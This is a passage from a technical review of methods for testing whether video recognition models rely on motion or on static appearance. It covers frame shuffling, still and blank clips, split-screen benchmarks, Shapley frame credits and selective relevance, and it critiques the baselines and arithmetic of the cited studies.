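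The zero drop in accuracy comes from a test set of only 51 scenes. The model got 31 right before shuffling and 31 after, but not necessarily the same ones. The result also doesn't hold for video models in general, since the attentive readouts for the other five models lost between 16 and 27 points under shuffling. Those losses could come from the changed order, the jumps between frames, or both.

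### What to compare a drop with

The second test used Minimal Video Pairs (MVP). Each pair has two similar-looking clips with opposite answers, one possible and one impossible, and counts as correct only if the readout gets both right. An MLP readout on V-JEPA scored 87.3 per cent on the original clips and 0 per cent on still clips.

A score of zero sounds as though the readout did worse than guessing, and in a sense it did. But a readout that answers both members of a pair alike must get exactly one of them right, so it never earns credit for the pair. If it answers "possible" with probability $q$ regardless of the clip, its expected score is

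$$q(1-q),$$

which is at most 25 per cent, for coin-flipping, and falls to zero for a readout that always gives the same answer. Such a readout would still be right on half of the individual clips.

Giving both still clips in a pair the same answer would also be reasonable. The two videos look similar, and if the chosen frames come from before the crucial event, the still clips may be almost identical. A clip in which nothing happens doesn't violate any law of physics, so "possible" is a defensible answer to both.

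The same result looks much smaller when measured by individual clips. If 87.3 per cent of the pairs are fully right, then between 87.3 and 93.6 per cent of the clips are right, depending on how many of the remaining pairs are half right. If the readout gives every still clip the same answer, it gets 50 per cent of them right. Accuracy then falls by 37 to 44 points when measured by clips, compared with 87 points when measured by pairs.

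A drop therefore has to be compared with the score of a readout that has no useful information. Punzo and colleagues provide such a baseline for the attentive readouts. They retrained these readouts with labels randomly swapped within each pair, to check that the readouts were not scoring well simply because they were flexible. Accuracy on individual clips was close to 50 per cent, but the pair score was only 9 to 17 per cent, presumably because the readouts still tended to give similar clips the same answer.

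Their pair scores on MVP, in per cent, are as follows.

| Attentive readout on | Original clips | Shuffled clips | Still clips | Trained on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 95.1 | 72.1 | 10.6 | 10.1 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 21.5 | 8.8 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 94.9 | 81.2 | 15.5 | 17.0 |
| VideoMAE | 92.0 | 69.8 | 16.5 | 13.5 |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 91.1 | 56.7 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| LTX-Video | 84.2 | 35.0 | 9.8 | 12.0 |

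On still clips, most of the readouts do about as well as readouts that never had correct labels. The main exception is V-JEPA 2, which scores 21.5 per cent, well above its baseline of 8.8 per cent but below the 25 per cent expected from coin-flipping.

With a baseline $s_0$, one can express a drop as a share of what the model had to lose:

$$\frac{s_{\text{original}}-s_{\text{altered}}}{s_{\text{original}}-s_0}.$$

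For V-JEPA this gives 27 per cent under shuffling and 99 per cent on still clips. For LTX-Video, shuffling alone removes 68 per cent.

On IntPhys2, a readout that scores four clips at random ranks the two possible ones highest one time in six, or 16.7 per cent of the time. On still clips, V-JEPA 2.1 fell 45 points to 15.7 per cent and V-JEPA 2 fell 61 points to 17.6 per cent, so both ended at about chance level. V-JEPA 2 lost more because it started higher, so its larger drop does not show that it depends more on change between frames.

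The still-clip result is safer to treat as a lower bound on what static appearance can provide, although Punzo and colleagues call it an upper bound. The clip contains only one random frame, and the readout was not trained on still clips. The result could well be higher with a different frame or a readout trained on such clips.

Ratios also need care, because a single clip can dominate the average when its denominator is close to zero. Mänttäri and colleagues divided the fall from holding frames by the fall from reversing them, so the denominator is close to zero when reversal barely matters. For I3D on Something-Something, the ratio averaged 8.4, with a standard deviation of 47. That average left out clips where either fall was 0.001 or less, and with a much lower threshold it became 215. They also subtracted one fall from the other, which avoids this problem. The difference averaged 0.20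 for I3D and 0.08 for the convolutional LSTM.

### One real frame and nineteen blank ones

The choice of filler is especially important for blank frames. *Temporal Preservation over Processing* (Tomotaki-Dawoud, Hilsmann and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of input alterations called TemporalLens and applies it to video detectors, which locate things in a frame instead of labelling the whole clip. TemporalLens blanks a frame by filling it with the dataset's average colour, because black or grey would take the input further from the training data.

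One of their tasks is to take 20 frames, covering about two seconds, and locate 23 body points on a dairy cow in the last frame. They compare two detectors. The "stacked 2D" model treats the 20 frames as extra colour channels of a single picture, while the 3D model has filters that span time. The scores below are mean average precision, where 1 is perfect.

| Alteration | Blank frames out of 20 | Stacked 2D | 3D |
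|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.953 | 0.960 |
| Duplicate every third frame | 0 | 0.954 | 0.950 |
| Shuffle all but the last frame | 0 | 0.809 | 0.669 |
| Coarsen the middle 60 per cent | 0 | 0.943 | 0.372 |
| Blank the last frame | 1 | 0.246 | 0.880 |
| Blank the first 20 per cent | 4 | 0.900 | 0.912 |
| Blank the first half | 10 | 0.337 | 0.540 |
| Blank every other frame | 10 | 0.320 | 0.399 |
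| Blank the first 80 per cent | 16 | 0.182 | 0.432 |
| Keep only the last frame | 19 | 0.000 | 0.390 |

The zero in the bottom row, where only the last frame is left, is puzzling. Tomotaki-Dawoud and colleagues describe the 2D model as depending mainly on that frame, and the fall to 0.246 when it is blank supports them. Either the model also needs information about movement from the earlier frames, or the 19 blank frames stop it from using the last one.

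Most of the other rows also suggest that the blank frames themselves lower the score. Scrambling the order of the first 19 frames lowers the 2D model's score by only 14 points, and reducing most of the middle frames to coarse blocks lowers it by just one, so the model seems to need neither much detail in those frames nor their correct order. When the last frame is intact, the scores also fall steadily as the number of blank frames grows. With ten blank frames, the score is nearly the same whether they fill the first half of the clip or alternate with real ones.

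The design of the 2D model suggests how this could happen. A filter in its first layer adds up contributions from all 20 frames at once:

$$z=\sum_{t=1}^{20}w_t\cdot p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the patch of frame $t$ under the filter and $w_t$ the weights for that frame. Suppose the weights are the same for every frame and the scene hardly moves. The filter then measures the average picture, which involves no motion at all. If a tester replaces 19 frames with one flat colour, any contrast between cow and background shrinks to a twentieth of its normal strength. Later layers trained on normal contrast could easily miss the cow. The result would be a score of zero from a model that relies purely on appearance.

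The real model can't weight all frames equally, since blanking the last one alone does so much damage. But the other frames only need enough combined weight that removing them outweighs the contribution of whatever remains.

The same kind of filler is sometimes less harmful. On surgical videos, a stacked 2D model scored 0.852 on full 12-frame clips and 0.743 with only the last frame kept. Blanking the last frame lowered the score to 0.088, so this model probably puts most of its weight on that frame and is less affected by blanks elsewhere. The difference between the two tasks may therefore reflect how the models weight the frames as much as how heavily they rely on movement.

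Testing the cow model on a still clip made from the last frame would be a good way to settle the question. The clip contains no more information about the cow than the last frame with 19 blanks, but it restores the normal contrast. If the score rose from zero to about 0.8, the blank frames caused the drop. If it stayed near zero, lost movement would be a much more plausible explanation, although the model would also be receiving a fully still input for the first time. The duplication test is encouraging but much milder, since it replaces only six of the 20 frames with copies of their neighbours. Tomotaki-Dawoud and colleagues could also train the models with some blank frames, which they did not do.

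The 3D model's score of 0.880 with the last frame blank is also weaker evidence that it uses motion than it seems. The paper says that the model reconstructs the pose from earlier frames, but the second-to-last frame is only about a tenth of a second older, and a cow barely moves in that time. The model could score well by giving the pose from that frame, without using motion. Blanking the last five frames would be a harder test.

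Blacking out or shuffling frames can even improve a model's score. Osmanli, Cheng and Gong (2026), in *Grounding Video Reasoning in Physical Signals*, tested how well ten video language models, which take video and text together, identify what happens in a clip, when and where. On a score that combines all three answers, five of the models did at least slightly better with half the frames blacked out than on the original clips, and eight did better with the frames shuffled.

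Part of this gain must come from answers that happen to fit, because the time counted as correct stayed the same even after shuffling had scattered the event over the whole clip. The gain can hardly mean that the models understood the events better. Osmanli and colleagues found the gains mostly among clips with weak original results, where scores had little room to fall. Some of that pattern would appear by chance alone, since an unusually bad first result tends to improve on a second attempt. The researchers treat their alterations as diagnostic, not as proof of a cause. In any test of this kind, a drop near zero may be a real loss offset by an accidental gain of similar size.

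### A still clip beside the real one

Another way to use a still clip is to show it next to the moving one and ask the model to choose between them. *PixFoundation 2.0* (Siam, 2025) does this in a benchmark called MoCentric-Bench, which tests models that outline an object in a video in response to a phrase such as "the elephant walking to the left". The left half of the screen shows the real video, and the right half shows a single frame from it throughout. Only the elephant on the left is walking, so the model should outline that one alone.

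A still clip on its own would be a poor test here. Nothing in it walks, so the correct response is to outline nothing, and a model that never outlined anything would get full marks. In the split screen, the model has to find the walking elephant and reject the still copy.

Any split screen might confuse a model, whatever it shows, so Siam replaces the still clip with a blank image as a control. The scores average two measures: the overlap between the outlined area and the correct one, and the accuracy of the outline.

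| Model | Video alone | Beside a blank image | Beside a still clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMPM | 37.2 | 36.4 | 22.6 |
| VideoGLAMM | 48.2 | 47.9 | 21.6 |
| RGA | 56.1 | 54.7 | 28.2 |
| Sa2VA | 58.9 | 54.8 | 28.5 |

The blank image lowers VideoGLAMM's score by 0.3 points and the still clip lowers it by 26.6, so the layout alone explains almost none of the loss. For Sa2VA, the layout explains about 4 of the 30 points lost. TemporalLens lacks a similar control, which would show how much the filler lowers performance when no information is missing.

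But the blank half contains no elephant, so this control doesn't isolate the effect of a second elephant. Suppose a model outlines objects perfectly but cannot tell the moving copy from the still one. If it outlines both, half of the outlined area is wrong, so the overlap score drops to 50 per cent and the outline score to about 67 per cent, for an average of 58 per cent. If it picks one copy at random, it averages 50 per cent.

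VideoGLAMM, RGA and Sa2VA kept between 45 and 50 per cent of their original scores, roughly what we would expect if they chose without using motion. LMPM kept 61 per cent, and GPT-5 kept 68 per cent of a low original score of 33.5. These two may have used motion a little, but the arithmetic is too rough to be sure.

Two features of the test favour the still copy. First, some phrases in the benchmark describe things that don't move, such as a parked vehicle, so both copies fit. Siam removed these 148 of the 793 cases, and Sa2VA's score still fell by half, from 60.6 to 30.5. The second feature is harder to remove. A language model picks the repeated frame from the middle of the described action, so the still copy shows a pose that suggests the action throughout, while the real video may show the action only briefly. A model that can use motion could still choose the copy with the stronger static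 evidence. Using a still clip from just before the action would make the comparison more even.

Siam's second test avoids that imbalance by placing the real video beside its own reversal, so both halves contain the same frames. GPT-4o rewrites the phrase to fit the reversed half, changing "walking to the left" to "walking to the right", for example. A manual check kept only 152 of the 793 phrases, because the other rewritten phrases did not clearly pick out one half. On those 152, Sa2VA scored 61.1 when it received the reversed video alone and 37.0 when the original played beside it. It kept 61 per cent of its score, again close to what a model would keep by outlining both copies.

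Some of the weakness seems to come from training. Siam fine-tuned another model, Molmo 2.0, on data that included split-screen videos with a still copy in one half. Its score rose from 40.5 to 48.6 when the video was shown beside a still clip, and stayed at 70 on ordinary videos. Its score beside a reversed video rose from 33.1 to 38.1. Fine-tuning without the split-screen videos gave only 32.9, so additional training alone does not explain that gain. The split-screen videos contained no reversed copies, so Molmo cannot have learned from them to reject reversed copies specifically. The larger gain beside a still clip is less convincing, because the model may have learned only to recognise a frozen picture.

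## Crediting frames by leaving them out instead of replacing them

Still clips, held frames and blank frames all replace what the tester removed with something else. In *Play Fair*, Price and Damen (2020) wanted to measure how much each frame contributes to a class score without filler. They rejected duplicated frames as off-distribution, citing Huang and colleagues. Retraining a model for every possible selection of frames would take far too long, so they used models that accept shorter sequences, where leaving out a frame only shortens the input.

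### What a frame adds to the others

Suppose a model of this kind receives two frames from a video of someone closing a cupboard. The door is open in the first frame and shut in the second. The model gives the class "closing something" these scores:

| Frames | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| First only | 0.2 |
| Second only | 0.3 |
| Both, in order | 0.9 |

The *marginal contribution* of a frame is the change in score when it joins a particular set of other frames. For frame $i$ and a set $S$ that doesn't contain it,

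$$\Delta_i(S)=f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S).$$

The first frame adds 0.2 when it comes alone and 0.6 when the second is already there, so it adds 0.4 on average. The second frame adds 0.3 or 0.7, an average of 0.5. Price and Damen call this average the *Element Shapley Value*. For a video of $n$ frames, it is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq X\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\Delta_i(S),$$

where $X$ is the full set of frames and $|S|$ is the number of frames in $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the frames in $S$ come before frame $i$ if all the frames join in a random order. That order only decides which frames are present. The model always receives them in their original sequence, so the method never tests a shuffled or reversed video.

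The credits always add up to the score of the whole video minus the score of an empty one. A model has no output for an empty video, so Price and Damen set its score to the share of training videos that belong to the class. The 0 in the table is a simplification.

### The part that needs both frames

Separately, the two cupboard frames score 0.2 and 0.3. The remaining 0.4 of the total exists only when both are present:

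$$0.9-0.2-0.3=0.4.$$

The Shapley value splits this joint part evenly, as in the earlier example of appearance and motion, so each frame gets its own score plus 0.2. The resulting credits of 0.4 and 0.5 don't show that nearly half of the score depends on the combination of frames.

The joint part is the closest thing in this method to dynamic evidence, because no single frame shows the door going from open to shut. But a joint part can also arise without motion. If one frame shows a leash and another shows a dog, a model may give dog walking a high score only when it has both, in either order. Swapping the cupboard frames would help distinguish these cases. If the score stayed at 0.9, the model would not be using the order that separates closing from opening.

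A frame-averaging model also has a nonzero joint part. It would score 0.25 on the pair, which gives a joint part of $0.25-0.2-0.3=-0.25$. *A Characterized Softmax for Distributing Standing Across Multiple Affiliations* (2026) calls a pair with a negative joint part redundant, but here the joint part is negative because the model averages scores instead of adding them, and it would be negative even if the two frames had nothing in common. For a test of motion, comparing 0.9 with the average of 0.25 is therefore more useful, because averaging the single-frame scores cannot account for the extra 0.65.

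### A classifier for each length

The main model that Price and Damen explain is based on the Temporal Relation Network (TRN), which Zhou, Andonian and colleagues describe in *Temporal Relational Reasoning in Videos* (2017). TRN extracts features from each frame separately, then compares ordered groups of two to eight frames. Price and Damen kept the frame features from a trained TRN unchanged and trained eight small classifiers on them, one for each group size from one to eight frames.

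Their *multi-scale model* runs each classifier on every selection of the right length, averages the results for each length, and then averages across lengths:

$$f^{\text{ms}}(X)=\frac1K\sum_{s=1}^{K}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{S\subseteq X,\ |S|=s} f^{s}(S),\qquad K=\min(n,8).$$

Here $f^s$ is the classifier for $s$ frames. The original TRN has no single-frame classifier, so $f^1$ is an addition that helps separate static from dynamic evidence. Because $f^1$ was trained on single frames, it computes the static score on familiar input.

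However, $f^1$ and $f^8$ are trained separately, so a high score from $f^1$ doesn't show that $f^8$ ignores change between frames. Retraining on still clips has the same problem. Price and Damen tried training the classifiers together, but they then did very poorly when tested individually.

The averaging also hides much of the joint part. Suppose the single-frame classifier gives the cupboard frames 0.2 and 0.3, and the pair classifier gives them 0.9 together. The multi-scale model then scores the pair at

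$$\tfrac12(0.25+0.9)=0.575.$$

The credits fall to about 0.24 and 0.34, and the joint part falls from 0.4 to 0.075, although the pair classifier is still as sensitive to the combination. A tester studying motion should therefore also look at the separate classifiers' scores before averaging them.

### Sampling the selections

An exact calculation requires a score for every selection of frames. Sixteen frames give 65,536 selections, including the empty one, and 49 frames give more than 500 trillion.

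Price and Damen reduce the computation by building the selections one frame at a time. They start with all the single frames, extend each in every possible way, and keep a random sample of the resulting pairs. They extend those pairs to triples, sample again, and continue up to the full video. Because each selection extends a shorter one, the multi-scale model can reuse scores already computed. They repeat the process several times and average the results.

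With up to 256 selections per length and four repetitions, the method used fewer than 19 per cent of the possible selections for 16-frame videos. Its estimated credits had a correlation of 0.99 with the exact ones. That test covered 1,000 videos for which the full input raised the class score by at least 0.05, which excluded cases where the credits would be tiny and harder to estimate. For a 49-frame video, sampling reduced the number of model evaluations to about 49,000. Nobody can check the estimated credits against exact ones at that length, but they followed the same pattern as the credits for 16 frames from the same video.

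### Half of the frames seemed to do harm

Price and Damen tested the method on the second version of Something-Something, using their rebuilt TRN and a Temporal Segment Network (TSN). The original TSN, described in *Temporal Segment Networks* (2016), scores short pieces of a video separately and then combines the scores. The version Price and Damen used averages across frames, so it works on inputs of any length without rebuilding.

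Extra frames helped TRN much more than TSN on the first version of Something-Something. Zhou and colleagues found that increasing the number of frames from two to seven raised accuracy from 16.7 to 18.5 per cent for TSN and from 22.2 to 31.0 per cent for TRN.

When TRN was given eight frames per video, an average of four had negative credit, meaning that they lowered the score for the correct class. Price and Damen then removed frames one by one, starting with the lowest credit. Accuracy rose by 20 per cent after four removals and was still no lower than originally after six. Removing the frames with the highest credit first made accuracy fall faster than any other order they tried.

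The credits are for the correct class, so the test uses the label to decide which frames to remove, much like the oracle selector of Huang and colleagues. Price and Damen acknowledge this advantage and say that some improvement is to be expected. The gain therefore doesn't mean that a deployed model, which has no label, could improve by dropping half its frames.

Negative credit can also come from the averaging. Suppose a frame-averaging model scores one frame at 0.1 and another at 0.6, so the pair scores 0.35. The weaker frame adds 0.1 when it comes alone but takes away 0.25 when it joins the stronger one. Its credit is

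$$\tfrac12(0.1-0.25)=-0.075,$$

although the frame is mild evidence for the class. "Distracting", the term that Price and Damen use for such frames, may therefore just mean less informative than the rest. This probably helps to explain why TSN had a much smaller share of frames with positive credit than TRN.

It may also partly explain why the share of helpful frames in TRN shrinks as the input gets longer. The multi-scale model has no classifier for more than eight frames, so it scores longer inputs only by averaging over shorter selections. Adding a frame to these inputs leaves the score unchanged on average, which means that any frame that raises the score must be offset by others that lower it.

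### Agreement with gradient methods

Price and Damen compared their credits with two methods that use gradients, which measure how strongly the score responds to small changes in the input or in a layer's features. *Grad-CAM* weights a layer's features by their gradients. *Integrated Gradients* adds up the gradients along a path from a reference input, here the average frame, to the real one. The table gives the correlations between the methods' frame credits.

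| Methods compared | TRN | TSN |
|---|---|---|
| Element Shapley Value and Integrated Gradients | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Element Shapley Value and Grad-CAM | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The lower agreement on TRN makes sense if its output depends on combinations of frames, because each method then divides the shared credit among the frames differently. In a real video of someone closing a cupboard, the Shapley method gave the most credit to a frame with the door open and one with the door just shut. Both gradient methods highlighted only the open-door frame.

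In the removal test, taking out the four lowest-ranked frames raised TRN's accuracy by only 8 per cent with Grad-CAM's ranking and 7 per cent with Integrated Gradients', compared with 20 per cent with the Shapley credits. Price and Damen conclude that their credits better represent each frame's importance to the model. But the Shapley credits average the model's responses to missing frames, which are also what the test measures, while neither gradient method uses the scores of shorter sequences. The result is good evidence that the Shapley credits predict the effects of removing frames, but weaker evidence that they describe how the model processes all eight frames together.

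### Credit for a frame is not credit for motion

In TRN, the later frames received the most credit for the class "plugging something into something". Price and Damen explain that these frames distinguish it from plugging something in and pulling it right out again. A late frame could do this alone, by showing the plug still in the socket, or only in combination with an earlier frame. Its credit is a single number that doesn't separate these two possibilities, just as a pixel's value in an attribution map doesn't separate shape from movement.

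Credit also depends on how many similar frames the video contains. If ten frames show the same open door, they share the credit for it, and each may look unimportant. *MoCKEFA* (Wijayasingha, 2026) therefore groups neighbouring frames that the model treats as interchangeable and gives credit to one *keyframe* per group. This makes the credits easier to read, but they still go to individual pictures.

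### Models that accept only one length

The credits describe the original model for TSN, but for TRN they describe the multi-scale replacement. A network with a fixed input length would also need a replacement. Wijayasingha objects that the credits then describe the new model rather than the one the tester wanted to explain.

Wijayasingha's alternative keeps the original network and fills each gap with a neighbouring keyframe. When one random group was removed, this filler shifted the network's internal features less than blank frames did. The average distance from the original features was about 0.009 with keyframes and 0.012 with blank frames on UCF-101, and 0.012 and 0.014 respectively on Something-Something. The smaller shift is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the altered clips resemble the clips the network was trained on. The Shapley calculation also has to remove many groups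 at once. When only one keyframe is left, its copies fill the whole input, and the network receives a still clip again.

*A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (Pollard and Wray, 2025) again used blank frames, computing Shapley values for six video language models with the missing frames set to zero. In one example, frames with very similar content received very different credits. The blanks may have contributed, but so may the sampling, since the study used 5,000 selections for inputs with as many as 180 frames plus the words of the question. Price and Damen found smoother credits in TRN, where exchanging a frame for one a few places away usually changed the credit only slightly.

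A network that can run on fewer frames than it was trained on may still classify them poorly. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Frame Flexible Network*, trained a video network called TSM on 16 frames and tested it on four. Its accuracy on Something-Something fell from 48.6 per cent with 16 frames to 20.6 per cent with four. The same design trained on four frames reached 39.7 per cent, so the missing frames cannot account for the whole drop. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the problem to normalisation layers, which rescale features using averages that depend on the number of frames.

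They then trained one network for 4, 8 and 16 frames, with shared filters and separate normalisation for each length. It scored 42.9, 48.2 and 50.8 per cent, better than three networks each trained for one length, so training for several lengths need not lower accuracy. But the network must be trained this way before anyone needs to explain it. The training also used evenly spaced frames, whereas removing a single frame leaves an uneven gap.

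Transformers may let a tester leave out frames without retraining the model. They divide an image into patches and process them as *tokens*, so a tester can delete some tokens and run the model on the rest. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, compared this with blacking out patches for a convolutional network. With half of each image removed, the convolutional network's answers shifted towards unrelated classes such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle", while the transformer's answers remained varied. Training with missing patches greatly changed how the convolutional network responded to them but barely affected the transformer, which suggests that deletion was already a fairly safe test for the transformer. Deleting all the tokens from one moment of a video is a different change, so a tester would have to check it separately.

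A 3D CNN has no such option, because its filters combine neighbouring frames from the first layer onwards. When such a network averages its scores over several clips, Price and Damen suggest treating each whole clip as the unit. For a ten-second Kinetics video, this could show which 16-frame clip contributed most to "juggling". It couldn't show whether the network relied on the throw or the balls, because both are in the same clip.

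## Separating motion within an explanation of the unaltered clip

A tester can avoid copied frames, blank frames and shortened inputs by explaining the unaltered clip and then separating out the motion within that explanation. Hiley and colleagues did this in 2020 with *selective relevance*, which they proposed as a replacement for subtracting still-clip maps.

### Keeping the relevance that changes

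The method starts with an ordinary attribution map $R$ and measures how sharply the relevance changes over time at each *voxel*, meaning one pixel in one frame:

$$G_t(R)=h_t' * R.$$

The star stands for convolution, the sliding weighted sum that a 3D CNN also uses. The term $h_t'$ is a *Sobel filter*, which finds edges in a photograph by subtracting the brightness on one side of a pixel from the brightness on the other. Along the time axis, it takes the difference between the relevance just before a frame and just after it, and smooths slightly over neighbouring pixels.

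The method keeps the original relevance wherever $G_t(R)$ exceeds a threshold and deletes the rest. The user sets the threshold in standard deviations, and Hiley and colleagues used four. As they write the rule, it keeps changes in only one direction, so it would treat a rise in relevance differently from an equally sharp fall. The whole step adds a millisecond or less to the time it takes to compute the map.

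The method takes the time derivative of the relevance map rather than the video, because the video changes wherever anything moves, including in regions that don't affect the model's prediction. If a region is irrelevant in every frame, its relevance stays near zero however much it moves. In a clip of a jet ski, the selective map keeps the jet ski and leaves out the surf and the buoys, although both were moving.

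### The test on UCF-101

Hiley and colleagues tested the method on a C3D network with 74 per cent test accuracy, using 12,219 clips from 1,010 UCF-101 videos. They applied it to maps from deep Taylor decomposition, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by one from *guided backpropagation*, which traces positive signals back to individual pixels.

Nobody knows the correct motion map for a real network, so the evaluation used optical flow as a substitute. It measured the percentage of voxels with positive relevance that also had positive flow, and how much of each original map the filter kept.

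| Base method | Overlap with flow, original map | Overlap with flow, selective map | Relevant voxels kept | Relevance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Taylor | 27.8% | 41.1% | 7.7% | 10.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 28.2% | 36.1% | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 42.9% | 45.8% | 41.9% | 36.9% |

They infer from the small amounts kept with deep Taylor and Grad-CAM that C3D has a strong bias towards context. They write that about 90 per cent of what is relevant to the network is stable over time and therefore probably contextual.

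The threshold accounts for much of that figure. Rises and falls in relevance largely cancel over a clip, so the average of $G_t(R)$ is close to zero. A standard result in statistics, Cantelli's inequality, then limits the share of voxels that can lie more than $n$ standard deviations above the average:

$$\text{share kept}\le\frac{1}{1+n^2}.$$

With $n=4$, the filter can keep at most 1 voxel in 17, or 5.9 per cent, even if the network relies only on motion. If half the voxels in a deep Taylor map count as relevant, the filter can keep at most 12 per cent of them, so 7.7 per cent is not especially low. Guided Grad-CAM marks far fewer voxels as relevant, which would help explain how it keeps 42 per cent of them. The share of relevance kept can exceed the share of voxels kept, but it also depends on the threshold. Lowering the threshold to two standard deviations would raise the limit on voxels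 to 20 per cent.

Hiley and colleagues recommend tuning the threshold for each dataset and task, and call the choice "most likely subjective". Tuning is reasonable if the aim is a picture that people can read, but it is a problem for measuring bias, because a tester who chooses the threshold can make the network look more or less dependent on motion.

Their other argument is that deep Taylor and Grad-CAM both indicate that motion matters little. This is weak evidence about C3D, because Grad-CAM would produce this result for almost any action. It uses the last convolutional layer, which has only two time steps in this network, and stretches them over 16 frames, so the relevance has little room to change within each half of the clip. In many cases, filtering left nothing in most frames. The conclusion does fit the small loss of accuracy that Huang and colleagues measured after their repairs.

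The base methods also mark different voxels as relevant. Deep Taylor and Grad-CAM maps overlapped by 37 per cent. Guided backpropagation overlapped with deep Taylor by 2.8 per cent and with Grad-CAM by 1.0 per cent. Because the filter can only delete relevance, any error in the original map carries over to the selective map.

### A model that cannot use motion

A frame-averaging model provides a test with a known answer, because a correct method must attribute none of the model's output to motion. Hiley and colleagues did not run this test, but it is simple enough to do by hand.

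Suppose the model looks for a small white object anywhere in the frame. The object is two pixels wide and moves one pixel to the right per frame. The attribution map correctly gives each of its pixels a relevance of 1 and everything else 0. Leaving out the smoothing, the filter produces these values for frame 2:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance in frame 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
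| Relevance in frame 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Relevance in frame 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Frame 3 minus frame 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kept in frame 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Four pixels in the frame change by 1 and the rest don't change. In a frame of $N$ pixels, the standard deviation is therefore $2/\sqrt{N}$. A change of 1 is more than four standard deviations whenever $N$ exceeds 64, and C3D's frames have 12,544 pixels.

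So selective relevance keeps half of the object's relevance and labels it motion, although the relevance moved only because the object did, and shuffling the frames wouldn't change the model's score. By this measure the model would look less biased towards context than C3D, which kept 10.5 per cent.

Subtracting still-clip maps gets this model right. Each frame contributes its own score divided by the number of frames, whatever the other frames contain. If $r(x_t)$ is the image classifier's map for frame $t$, then

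$$R_t(x)-R_t\!\left(x^{(t)}\right)=\frac{r(x_t)}{T}-\frac{r(x_t)}{T}=0,$$

provided that the attribution method credits each frame with its own score. The choice of slice, which caused trouble earlier, makes no difference here because all the slices of a still clip's map are the same.

The result is reversed for models A and B from the section on unfamiliar inputs, which agree on every clip that moves enough. Here selective relevance passes the test and subtraction fails it. If an attribution method depends only on how a model behaves near the real clip, it gives A and B the same map, and selective relevance then gives them the same motion map. Subtraction gives them different motion maps because A and B score the still clips differently, and maps that add up to different scores cannot match.

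Selective relevance can also miss motion that a model uses. Suppose a network recognises running from the swing of the legs, and the clip shows a runner on a treadmill. In a coarse map such as Grad-CAM's, the area around the legs may be equally relevant in every frame, so the filter would delete it as context.

The filter may even detect motion in a still clip. Anders and colleagues found that relevance in C3D concentrates at the two ends of a clip, including clips made from one repeated frame. Where relevance falls steeply enough towards the middle, selective relevance would report the change as motion. Running the method on a few still clips would test for this error, since a correct motion map of a still clip is empty.

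### Optical flow as a yardstick

The overlap that Hiley and colleagues measured is

$$P=\frac{\text{voxels with } R>0 \text{ and } O>0}{\text{voxels with } R>0},$$

where $O$ is the optical flow. The flow comes from the video alone. A map that simply copied the flow would score 100 per cent for every network, including one with random weights.

In the frame-averaging example, every voxel that the filter keeps lies on the moving object, so the overlap is also 100 per cent. But the map is entirely wrong about the model, because the correct map is empty. The overlap for an empty map is undefined, since it is zero divided by zero. A high overlap shows that the map marks things that move, which makes it look plausible but doesn't show that it is faithful to the model.

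The numbers also lack a baseline. A map that marked voxels at random would score whatever share of the video was moving, and the paper doesn't give that share. Deep Taylor and Grad-CAM start at 27.8 and 28.2 per cent, so close together that both may be near the random score. If the camera pans, nearly everything has some flow and nearly any map scores well. Hiley and colleagues say camera movement kept them from measuring how much of the relevant motion a map misses, but it affects the overlap too.

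Part of the improvement from filtering would probably occur whatever the network had learned. Zheng and colleagues argued that deep Taylor maps tend to resemble the input. If a map looks like the video, its derivative over time looks like the difference between neighbouring frames, which is largest where something moves. An untrained network might therefore show a rise similar to C3D's, from 28 to 41 per cent. Testing one would show how much of C3D's rise depends on what it learned.

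Guided backpropagation had the highest overlap, reaching 47.5 per cent without any filtering, but it agreed so little with the other two methods that Hiley and colleagues suspect it represents the network poorly.

More direct evidence comes from Vasu and colleagues, who search for the frames that a classifier needs. On Something-Something, their search includes a reward for choosing frames with a lot of flow. The correlation between the chosen frames and the amount of flow was 0.37 with this reward, but fell to −0.21 when the search was run without it on 50 clips. Without the reward, then, the search tended to choose frames with less movement.

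One test then removed the frames in order of importance and averaged the classifier's confidence as they were removed. The average was 0.152 with the flow reward and 0.096 without it, so removing the frames chosen without the reward lowered confidence more. A second test put the frames back one by one, but those chosen without the reward restored less confidence (0.186, compared with 0.334 with the reward). The evidence is mixed, and both tests fill gaps with copied frames, but it gives no reason to assume that the frames with the most movement matter most to the model.

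Even a network that takes optical flow as input may not use it to follow movement. *On the Integration of Optical Flow and Action Recognition* (2017) concludes that motion trajectories are not the main reason flow helps action recognition. A flow image also shows the outline of whatever is moving, which is close to static evidence.

Optical flow is more useful for building a test than for judging its results. In *Visually explaining 3D-CNN predictions for video classification*, Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues hide part of a video behind a rectangle and use the change in the class score to measure that part's importance. A fixed rectangle would soon uncover a moving object, so they move it with the flow. They also join rectangles that move similarly, so that one mask can hide a whole person. They use flow only to choose what to hide. But hiding a juggler's hands removes both their shape and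 their movement, so the result doesn't separate the two.

### How many frames a network combines

*Temporal Relevance Analysis for Video Action Models* (Fan, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses attribution to measure how far information travels between frames. The networks studied produce a class score at each frame position and average these scores. The method traces the score at position $i$ back to the input and adds up the relevance in each frame $j$, which gives a table of values $a_{ij}$. If the score at position 7 depends only on frame 7, all of its relevance is in $a_{77}$.

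Relevance propagation tends to highlight the same pixels for every class, so they make a second map with the signs of the final weights reversed. They subtract it from the first and keep only the positive differences, which should leave relevance specific to the class being explained.

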